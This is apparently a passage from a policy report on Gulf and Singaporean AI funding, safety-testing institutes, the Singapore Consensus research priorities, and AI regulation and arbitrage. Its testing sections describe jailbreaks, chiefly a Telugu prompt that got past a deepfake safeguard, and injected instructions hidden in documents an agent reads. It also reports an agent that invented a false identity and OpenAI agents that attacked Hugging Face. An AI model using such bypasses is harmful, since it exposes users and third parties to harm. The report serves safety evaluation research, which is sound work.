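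The argument has two other weaknesses. MGX is less patient than a traditional sovereign fund if much of the nearly $50 billion it raised came from outside investors who expect returns. Commercial pressure also comes from sources other than shareholders. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. A company with such commitments has to keep selling better models, even if its shareholders are patient. Spending their money on more such commitments increases the pressure.

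Critics argue the opposite, that state money feeds a race. Amodei's memo partly supports them, since he wanted Gulf capital to keep up with other developers. MGX finances all three competitors, so each can match the others' spending. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, the $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November would pay for about 290 megawatts of data centre capacity.

Anthropic raised well over $100 billion in its November share sales, so it could probably have replaced the money from GIC and MGX, which may have done little to speed up AI development. OpenAI's latest round, however, shrank even with UAE backing and would probably have been smaller without it. The UAE's investment in OpenAI therefore most likely sped up AI development a little, and it came with no known safety conditions.

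An investor with stakes in several rivals could in theory slow the race between them. If OpenAI delayed a model and lost customers to Anthropic, MGX's stake in Anthropic would gain part of what its stake in OpenAI lost. MGX would lose less than a fund that owned only OpenAI, so it could more easily support a delay. Its stakes are probably too small for it to bring about a delay alone, and competition authorities would object if it tried to coordinate the companies. It could still ask each company for the same outside testing. It should do so soon, because OpenAI will need MGX less once it can sell shares to the public.

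## Safety testing and research

An investor or host government that wants outside tests of a model needs someone who can run them. Singapore appears to be the only one of the five states with an AI safety institute. The institute tests models as agents and in several languages, and the government brings American and Chinese researchers together to discuss what they should study. Institutes in other countries use some of this work, but there is no public sign that a frontier developer has changed a model because of it.

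### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the institute's technical work, while IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The centre's grant is S$50 million over five years from October 2022, or about S$10 million (US$8 million) a year. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists many other uses for the money, including training engineers and helping companies share data safely. Britain, by comparison, gave the task force that became its own institute £100 million in 2023.

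The testing team at Singapore's institute is probably small. Singapore does not appear to publish a staff figure for the institute, but about a dozen of the people credited in each of its two largest tests seem to be from Singapore, and some of them work for IMDA.

The institute mainly tests agents and the use of AI in languages and cultures other than English. It also studies how AI affects people, including whether users become emotionally dependent on it. The university research behind the institute is broader, and much of it lies outside frontier AI safety. An early project list from the Digital Trust Centre includes work on fairness, hallucination and explaining a model's decisions, but no project title mentions weapons or loss of control. Newer funding is closer to frontier safety. AI Singapore, a national programme, has offered up to S$1.2 million per project for research on the safety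 and evaluation of agents, according to its *AI Research-Governance*. The national AI research plan also gives priority to general-purpose AI that can handle complex tasks (Malay Mail, 2026), so it could make models more capable as well as safer.

The institute has announced no agreement to test a frontier model before its release. The British and American institutes have such agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the resulting tests in their system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Singapore has no law requiring developers to hand over unreleased models. The US government can restrict access to even finished models. In mid-2026 it temporarily barred non-Americans from two of Anthropic's strongest models, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race*.

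Singapore's IMDA has also worked with Anthropic on a project that tested models in English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, which Anthropic described publicly in 2024. Later that year, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from across Asia tried to make chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, produce harmful or biased answers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how the organisers used the results to build new tests. Anthropic is not known to have changed Claude as a result of either project.

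### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which safety research was most urgent. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the final declaration at a summit in Paris two months earlier. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the text from the Singapore meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

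A committee of eight scientists prepared the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Its members included the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing lists of research priorities, then sent the draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person. The organisers revised the text over several rounds until it reflected what they considered broad agreement. *The Singapore Consensus* describes no vote, and it notes that contributors gave their own views and not those of their employers, so OpenAI did not commit itself to anything by sending staff.

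The text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- Risk assessment, which means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. The priorities include more precise measurement, tests for dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Building trustworthy systems. Developers need better ways to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.
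- Control after deployment. This covers monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong, as well as preparing society for failures.

The boundaries depend on what counts as "the system". A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if the system includes it, and a form of control if not.

Song and colleagues explain why competitors might work together on some safety testing and research. Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and AI developers could similarly share risk assessment methods without giving away much of commercial value. This is plausible, but it also helps explain why so many people could agree on the text. It leaves out policy questions, such as when a developer should delay a release, on which the participants would probably have disagreed much more.

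### What the 2026 meeting added

The second International Scientific Exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors include staff of the main American developers, people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and one person from the UAE's G42.

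The new text makes societal resilience a fourth area, because attempts to prevent misuse and accidents have not kept up with the number of incidents. It also gives more attention to models that recognise when someone is testing them, and to developers' growing use of AI to supervise other AI. Another priority is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The group estimates that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

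A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Others cover the ability to interrupt an agent and the stability of groups of agents working together. The companion report draws on practices that developers described, so its principles are probably more a record of what some companies already do than a call for new practices.

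Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, opened the meeting by asking developers to be open about what their systems can do and what safeguards they have. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she also announced a scheme to accredit private AI testers, so that companies using AI would know which testers to trust. She welcomed offers of funding for the research priorities but gave no amounts.

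Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues identify the main limitation of their own work when they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A list of research priorities cannot provide those incentives. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two months after the meeting, even though an OpenAI researcher had contributed to the 2026 text. The principles for agents were published only that month, so the attack was not a fair test of them, but a company can evidently help write good advice that its own test teams do not follow.

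### The joint tests of chatbots and agents

Singapore does much of its testing with the other members of the international network of safety institutes, which does not include China. The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

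Singapore, Britain and the United States led the network's first joint exercise, a small trial in late 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability, and its main purpose was to find out whether institutes could test a model together. The next two exercises were more substantial. Singapore led the second and took charge of the part of the third that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. (The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), an Australian government page, also credits Japan and Britain with leading the second.)

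| | Second exercise: chatbots | Third exercise: agents (Singapore's part) |
|---|---|---|
| First published | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| Tests per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Scoring | People, compared with one AI judge | People, compared with two AI judges |
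| Average share of safe results | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| How often AI judges disagreed with people | Up to 19%, depending on language | 15–41%, depending on judge and language |

The second and third exercises both used English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The second also included Cantonese and Malay, and the third included Hindi instead.

### Why a safeguard can fail in another language

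In the second exercise, Singapore's institute ran the prompts through Moonshot, the country's open-source testing software. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Annotators at the participating institutes then decided whether each answer was acceptable, and the organisers compared the annotators' decisions with an AI judge's.

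*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. English did worse than other languages on privacy, however.

In one prompt, the testers asked both models how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both refused when the prompt was in English. When it was in Telugu, a language of southern India, both replied in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the ethics section.

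The model clearly had a safeguard against this request, but the Telugu wording did not trigger it. Neither model officially supported Telugu. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and a model can learn to refuse certain English phrasings without learning to recognise the same request in a language it has seen much less. A warning at the end of an answer also makes it look responsible without removing any harmful content.

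Some apparent safety failures come from how a test prompt was translated. One English prompt asked a model to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". The Malay request sounded more innocent, so a model that complied with it had not necessarily lost its safeguard. The testers recommend rewriting prompts for each language instead of translating them literally.

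The second exercise had other weaknesses. The reported results come from a single run per language, and only one person annotated the Farsi and Telugu answers. The organisers did not say which model got which score, so the results put little public pressure on either developer. Neither model was at the frontier, but Singapore could download both without asking permission.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the second exercise as "extractive collaboration" with Kenya. Kenyan experts annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but they did not choose the models or define what to measure. The criticism is fair, and it applies to other participants too. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them.

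### Why agents are harder to test

Testers have to build a simulated environment for an agent to act in, whereas a chatbot test needs only a question and a way to judge the answer. In the third exercise, for example, a user might ask an agent to post several tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The testers had to create the file and a simulated posting tool, then check whether the agent noticed the password before posting. Other tasks began with a criminal request, or hid a malicious instruction in a document that the agent would read while doing something harmless.

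Faults in the simulated environment can look like mistakes by the agent. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept GitHub's usual search commands, but agents kept trying them. Translation created more faults, because a name might change in the task but not in the software the agent had to use. Some agents also identified the environment as simulated, and one created a false identity while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

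The scorers have to judge everything the agent did, as well as its final message. In some tasks an agent started carrying out a criminal request and then stopped to ask for more details. Human annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had already begun to help, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the crime was incomplete.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, suggest that the low pass rates may mean agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. However, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools, so the figures do not show how often agents did something dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The exercises also used different models and tasks. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of three tasks changes a score by about two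 percentage points.

Singapore and South Korea later tested agents on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks, with nobody trying to trick them. In one of Singapore's scenarios, two models completed the task fully correctly in every run, but none of those runs was fully safe in its handling of data, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). In the Korean institute's runs of two other scenarios, agents scored 81–100% for correctness but only 61–89% for safety. They tended to collect more information than they needed or send it to the wrong people. This may be the most useful result of Singapore's agent work, because a company that measures only whether an agent finishes its task would miss the problem.

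Leaks of customer records are not among the severe harms that frontier AI safety focuses on. The third exercise's work on cyberattacks, which Britain led, is much closer to those harms. But the skills used in testing for leaks still apply, because a test for loss of control also needs a realistic environment, a record of every step, and a way to tell whether an agent was safe or merely incompetent.

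### The agent framework and the ASEAN network

In January 2026 IMDA published a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use agents. It has four parts: limiting in advance what an agent can do, keeping particular people accountable for it, adding technical controls and tests, and making sure users know their responsibilities. For instance, a bank could let an agent prepare a payment but require an employee to approve it. The framework mostly concerns what happens after a developer has trained a model.

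Singapore's work on AI agents has so far mainly produced guidance. The companion report on agents, published in July 2026, cites Singapore's approach alongside those of the United States, China and the European Union, so the country's framework has probably influenced the wider discussion a little. No frontier developer is known to have redesigned an agent to comply with it.

The leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in October 2025 to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network, on Malaysia's initiative. The network could help the region's smaller countries share testers and test data in their own languages, which few of them could pay for alone, but it does not appear to have published any model evaluations. Singapore's AI safety institute already runs workshops and red-teaming challenges with its neighbours, and these have so far been of more practical help to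 the region than the network.

### The UAE's models and safety research

The UAE is better known for publishing models than for testing them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, released the open-weight model Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is less than a twentieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Most of the institute's later Falcon models are much smaller.

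The institute warned that Falcon 180B would reproduce biases from the internet and advised anyone building a product on it to add safeguards. The warning was honest, but this approach left most of the safety work to users. The danger was probably modest, since better models were already available.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) has published more on safety. In September 2025 it and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one from China's Alibaba. The developers reported an average score of 0.75 out of 1 across four groups of safety tests, with only 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. They deserve credit for publishing a weak score, but they released the model despite it. Within days, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI bypassed the model's safeguards by reading its visible reasoning, which revealed the rules it was applying.

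The research that the university releases for others to use is more valuable. Its researchers worked with partners in Australia to create Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse, and other groups have since included it in larger tests. The university has also released some models together with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Researchers need these to study how a behaviour develops during training, and frontier developers rarely publish them. This work helps safety only indirectly, but the UAE's ministers and funds have produced nothing comparable.

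### Who uses the results

Other testers are the clearest users of Singapore's work. In July 2026, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommended looking at Singapore's Moonshot for existing tests, alongside Inspect, the British institute's software. It also directs readers to an IMDA guide to testing applications built on language models. Singapore has worked with Japan on translating safety tests and with Canada on whether AI judges are consistent across languages. Singapore also wrote the network's advice on testing a complete product instead of just the model inside it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

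This adoption is real but limited. The network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards and mostly leaves out agents, the two subjects on which Singapore has done the most work. The network plans to work on agents next, and adopting methods from the third exercise would be stronger evidence of Singapore's influence.

There is much less evidence that frontier developers use the work. No system card is known to credit Singapore's institute with a test that affected a release, and no developer has publicly attributed a change in a model to the joint exercises. Vij and colleagues included lessons for developers but acknowledged that developers might already know about some of the problems. A developer could have used the examples to improve its safeguards in Telugu or Malay, and outsiders would probably never find out. But the exercises were designed mainly to improve testing methods, so they are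 unlikely to have changed a frontier model.

The institute could increase its influence most quickly by agreeing with one developer to test an unreleased model in languages that the developer's own staff test badly. Singapore has an advantage in these languages over the much larger British and American institutes. Developers would have a commercial reason to agree because they want customers in Asia, and a paragraph in the model's system card would show whether the results had made any difference.

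### A neutral meeting place without power

The scientific exchanges may do more for frontier AI safety than the tests. The testing network does not include China, while Singapore's meetings have twice brought the two leading AI powers together. A researcher from Huawei, which is under American sanctions, would probably find it harder to attend a meeting in Washington than in Singapore. Engineers who have already debated how to test for loss of control may also find it easier to warn each other when something goes wrong.

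Other hosts can offer some of this. Chinese and Western scientists have also discussed AI safety in Venice and Shanghai. Singapore's advantage is that its government pays for the meetings, has working relations with both sides, and can follow up through its own institute.

Singapore cannot make anyone act on the results. Teo acknowledged in her speech that countries like Singapore "may not control the frontiers of AI development". The larger powers are also open about putting their own interests first. NIST (2026), which houses the American testing centre, wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the testing network. A government with that aim is unlikely to slow one of its own companies because participants at a meeting in Singapore recommended more caution.

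Singapore's lack of power may also be the reason people attend the exchanges. If it could block a release or publish a company's confidential results, the American and Chinese developers would send lawyers or stay away. Singapore could still ask them for more than a list of priorities. For instance, an American and a Chinese developer could each run the same test of whether a model evades human oversight and bring the results to the next exchange. The research funding that Teo mentioned could pay for this project.

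## Domestic AI rules and regulatory arbitrage

Singapore's institute can only ask developers for measures such as a safety test before a model's release, but a government can require them by law. The UAE, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan have all written rules or guidance on AI, but these put almost no binding duties on companies that train frontier models. A developer might therefore engage in regulatory arbitrage, using one of these states to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. EU law would still apply to a model meant for European customers, so moving its training run to Abu Dhabi would not help much. The rules leave a bigger gap for models that a company uses only internally, or that a non-American company sells only in countries with weak rules.

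### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the UAE and Singapore and counting the European Union as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of each jurisdiction, and outside experts checked the results. The researchers kept 101 documents, from statutes to national strategies, and split them into individual provisions in four areas:

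- Systemic risk assessment: whether anyone has to work out if a model could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- Evaluation and verification: who has to test a model, or check what others claim about it.
- Prohibitions and monitoring: what the rules ban, and who watches for breaches.
- Serious incident reporting: who has to tell the authorities after a model has caused serious harm.

They found 382 provisions. They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing, so a reader can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody checked.

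Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. The provisions on evaluation are weaker still, since only six of the 136 are binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the paper's own findings include two binding provisions that apply to developers, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, so Korea looks like an exception. Either way, neither the UAE nor Singapore has such a duty.

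These counts measure how much a government has written, which can be very different from how much it demands. Schwab and colleagues did not examine whether anyone obeys the rules. They also left out defence and national security, which could matter in the UAE, where the national security adviser also runs the main AI companies and may well have given them instructions that no outsider has seen.

### Rules in the UAE and Singapore

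The UAE has 32 provisions in the dataset, more than Singapore's 27, but only two of the UAE's are binding. Both are in the data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own regulators, and set conditions on the commercial use of AI systems. They would not apply to a training run at Stargate UAE, which is in a different emirate.

Schwab and colleagues found few prohibitions concerning loss of control anywhere, and nearly three quarters of them are in Emirati documents. For example, in its 2022 ethics principles, the UAE's AI ministry opposes systems that could autonomously hurt or deceive people. But the principles are advisory, so a developer could ignore them without breaking any law.

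The UAE's central bank has probably done more to create a working rule. In February 2026 it published guidance telling banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is formally only guidance, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. A Dubai bank that bought services from OpenAI would presumably need OpenAI's help with the review. However, the review would not cover whether the supplier's model could help someone build a weapon.

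Schwab and colleagues also classify Abu Dhabi's AI council and the UAE's new federal AI and Data Authority as having enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 specialised AI bodies they found have such powers. Lawyers who studied the announcement of the federal authority in June were less sure that it would be given these powers. Even if it is, the UAE has no binding federal rule on frontier models for it to enforce.

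Singapore has measures in all four areas, but most are voluntary. Its only provision on systemic risk is in the AI Verify testing framework, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, among others. Its 2024 framework for generative AI recommends that companies report incidents above a severity threshold, but does not set the threshold. The firmest commitment is the government's own pledge, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models.

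Three of Singapore's 13 documents are binding law. The country can evidently pass strict rules quickly, as it did when it banned deepfakes of election candidates. It has chosen not to do this for model testing, probably because it wants developers to keep coming.

### Saudi Arabia's risk framework

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Its most relevant document is the Saudi Data and AI Authority's national framework for managing AI risks. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates the framework's publication to April 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* dates its adoption to 14 July.

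The framework applies to every public and private organisation in the kingdom, and the systems it covers include large language models. Under it, an organisation should describe its system, list and score the risks, decide how to handle each one, and monitor the system after launch. The framework's own list of risks includes cyberattacks, loss of human control and harm from several systems acting together. But it sets no rules for testing models, and Gowling WLG describes it as a flexible guide.

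The scoring method suits office software better than frontier models. An organisation rates a harm's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 each and multiplies the two numbers. A threat to public safety can get the highest impact score, 4. If it has less than a 1% chance of happening in a year, it scores 1 for likelihood, so its total is 4, which counts as "medium". A trivial harm that is almost certain to happen gets the same total. A disaster would need at least a 50% chance of happening in a given year to reach the top category.

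A frontier developer would have good reason to delay a model with a 0.9% annual chance of causing a catastrophe. The framework lets an organisation stop such a system, but the medium score alone would not indicate that it should. In the official worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports, and all eight risks are also rated medium.

### Data centres under foreign law

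On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that it would create three types of AI hub and introduce "data embassies", data centres where a foreign entity's data and software would be subject to foreign law. One type, the private hub, would be operated by a single foreign country, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Technology companies could also benefit. CMS reports that the kingdom has not enacted the draft.

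The draft is about data centres in general, and Bird & Bird's *KSA* notes that it mentions AI specifically only in the title. The idea of keeping data in one country under another's control has a precedent in Europe. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep Estonian government data in Luxembourg under Estonian control, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia wanted a safe copy of its records abroad, whereas a Gulf data centre for foreign companies would use the same legal device for a very different purpose.

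The effect on safety would depend on whose law applied. A hub under the law of an EU country might bring some European protections, while one under American federal law would face few binding rules on model safety. Companies that could choose between several foreign laws would have a reason to choose a lenient one.

Saudi Arabia would also give up some authority. Its inspectors might have no right to enter the hub or demand records, and an agreement with the foreign government could make it hard to add such a right later. The kingdom would still control the electricity but would know even less about what it was powering. This lack of access is the main attraction for customers worried about Saudi surveillance, and it would protect their data. A government could keep that protection and still reserve the right to be told about large training runs and serious accidents.

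### Kazakhstan's AI law

Unlike Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Kazakhstan has a general AI law. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 18 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires owners to manage the risks of their AI systems and update their risk assessment at least once a year. Owners also classify their own systems as low, medium or high risk. They need an outside audit only if they want their systems on an official list of trusted systems.

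Kazakhstan's law bans creating or operating some kinds of AI system in the country, including those that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them by their social behaviour. An owner who finds a risk of this kind must act immediately and may have to shut the system down. But the law does not require the owner to notify the ministry, and none of the bans specifically covers weapons, hacking or loss of control.

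The law comes closest to frontier safety in its treatment of autonomy. It defines a "highly autonomous" system as one whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, which is similar to what researchers mean by loss of control. The law does not ban such systems and leaves the details to other laws. It also defines an AI model as software "developed to perform specialized tasks", which fits a general-purpose model awkwardly.

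Kazakhstan's law therefore does little about frontier risks, and the country has no large foreign AI cluster to apply it to. The Gulf states have such data centres or are building them, but they have no comparable law.

### When moving pays

A company has a financial reason to move an activity when

*S* > *M* + *L*

Here *S* is what it saves by avoiding the stricter rules, *M* is the cost of moving, and *L* is the expected loss from penalties and lost markets. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

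The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose country A makes a developer pay for outside tests before a large training run. The tests cost $30 million and delay the model by a month, which loses another $70 million in sales, so avoiding the rule saves $100 million (*S*). Country B has no such rule, and moving the run there costs $60 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that A will find a way to fine it $200 million, which adds an expected loss of $20 million. Moving therefore costs $80 million in total, less than the $100 million it saves, so the developer moves.

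Suppose Country A could also ban the model from its market, where the developer expects to earn $1 billion. A 10% chance of a ban would raise the expected cost of moving by $100 million, to $180 million, so the developer would stay. Country A could also keep the developer by making its tests quicker. If complying cost only $50 million, the developer would stay even without the threat of a ban.

The calculation changes with the activity. The next table, also with invented numbers in millions of dollars, assumes that A's rules apply only to what happens on its territory:

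| What the developer moves | Saving | Cost of moving | Expected loss | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company seat | 150 | 500 | 300 | No |
| Training run | 100 | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Use of a model inside the company | 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Sale to customers | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | No |

A company that moves its seat would find it hard to take its staff, investors and government contracts along. An American developer could also lose its place in the UAE's licence exemption for chips.

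A training run is easier to move if another country already has enough chips and power. The developer also needs good security there, because the newest model's weights would be on the site.

Internal use of a model is the easiest activity for an AI company to move to another country. Its researchers can stay in San Francisco and send their requests to servers abroad, much as companies that cannot buy chips rent them remotely. This is worrying because some of the most serious accidents may happen before a model has any customers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

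Sales are the hardest activity for an AI developer to move to another jurisdiction, because customers do not move with the company. A developer that stops selling in a large market avoids that market's rules but loses the revenue from it.

The model leaves out that some developers want to follow safety rules and that others would pay to avoid a scandal about moving abroad to escape them. It also leaves out that moving once makes the next move cheaper, so a company with data centres in many countries may need only a small saving to shift its work.

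### Which laws would still apply in Abu Dhabi

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Office can run its own tests, demand changes and take a model off the market, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

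California's SB 53 applies to AI developers regardless of where their servers are. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

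For a model trained in Abu Dhabi above both thresholds, the two laws would work roughly as follows:

| Who trains the model, and what for | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for sale in Europe | Applies | Applies |
| OpenAI, only for its own internal use | Mostly does not apply | Applies |
| An Emirati company, for sale in Europe | Applies | Applies only if the company has enough of a connection to California |
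| An Emirati company, for sale only in the Gulf | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

OpenAI could therefore not escape either law by training a model in Abu Dhabi that it meant to sell in Europe. If it obeyed both laws, moving would not reduce its compliance costs. The case in the second row is a bigger problem for the EU. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so California's law would provide more protection than the Act if OpenAI kept the model to itself.

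SB 53 is a fairly weak protection, however. It mostly requires disclosure, and the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, so a developer also has little to gain by escaping it. Moving the head office to another American state would probably not exempt a company that kept doing business in California, although a court might have to decide.

The last row matters only if an Emirati company trains a frontier model, and none has. Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi's large model from 2023, used less than half the compute set as the European threshold. G42 could perhaps train a model with much more compute using the chips it is now getting, and Abu Dhabi's rules would then matter a great deal.

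A developer can also avoid some duties without moving anything. South Korea's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and the model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face extra duties in Europe but not in Korea.

### How far European rules spread

Small states may get some of the benefit of European rules without passing their own. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, people in Dubai and Singapore use a model that had to meet European requirements. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results for Schwab and colleagues thought Switzerland was relying on this effect.

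Writers disagree about whether companies that follow EU rules in Europe will do the same elsewhere. The policy writer J. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that companies can give European customers full documentation and everyone else much less, because documents are cheap to vary once the model exists. M. V. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models concern the model itself, and that developers that sign the code would use the safer version everywhere because making a less safe one for each market would be expensive.

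Iradukunda is probably right about safeguards that a developer trains into a model, but a developer can more easily switch off filters and monitoring in particular countries. The AI Office also has too few staff for its job, and the code binds only the companies that sign it. A government in the Gulf would be unwise to assume that EU regulators had checked everything.

### Why developers go abroad

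One test of regulatory arbitrage is whether the company would have made the move if the rules had been the same in both places. OpenAI would almost certainly have gone to Abu Dhabi anyway, for the power, money and customers. The move even brought extra rules, because American officials attach conditions to chips in Abu Dhabi that do not apply in Texas.

The data-centre boom in Johor, across the border from Singapore, is a clearer example of arbitrage, though the rules were about land and electricity. It suggests that data-centre companies respond to rules when a good alternative is an hour's drive away.

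Developers have also talked about leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if the state blocked the company's restructuring, though OpenAI denied planning to do so. The California dispute was over charity law, not model safety, but a threat to leave can influence a government even if the company never moves.

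Uber's self-driving car programme is a well-documented case of a company moving tests to avoid a safety rule. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them and criticised California's regulation. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

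The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect, because a few cars are much easier to move than a training cluster. But it works well for internal use, which a developer can also move quickly and cheaply. The crash also does not prove that a Californian permit would have saved the pedestrian, since other companies' permits did not make their cars safe.

### Competing to regulate less

Competition for data centres can weaken safety rules even if no company moves to avoid them. If Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha all want the same data centre, each may hesitate to require inspections in case the others do not. Singapore would face the same problem with Johor. Every government could end up requiring nothing, even if all of them would prefer some rules.

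This is hard to observe because a law that nobody proposes leaves no record, and the public offers are about other things. In September 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, went to Silicon Valley to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital and access to markets (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026). The kingdom now plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, about seven times HUMAIN's target for 2030. A country trying to fill that much capacity has a strong reason to keep its customers happy, whether or not anyone mentions regulation.

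Schwab and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that governments with an AI industry to protect may avoid strict rules for fear of driving it away. Outside the EU, the most demanding bills in their sample come from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, while countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. But none of the four bills has passed, and South Korea has both a strong AI industry and a binding law. Schwab and colleagues treat the connection between industry and regulation as an open question.

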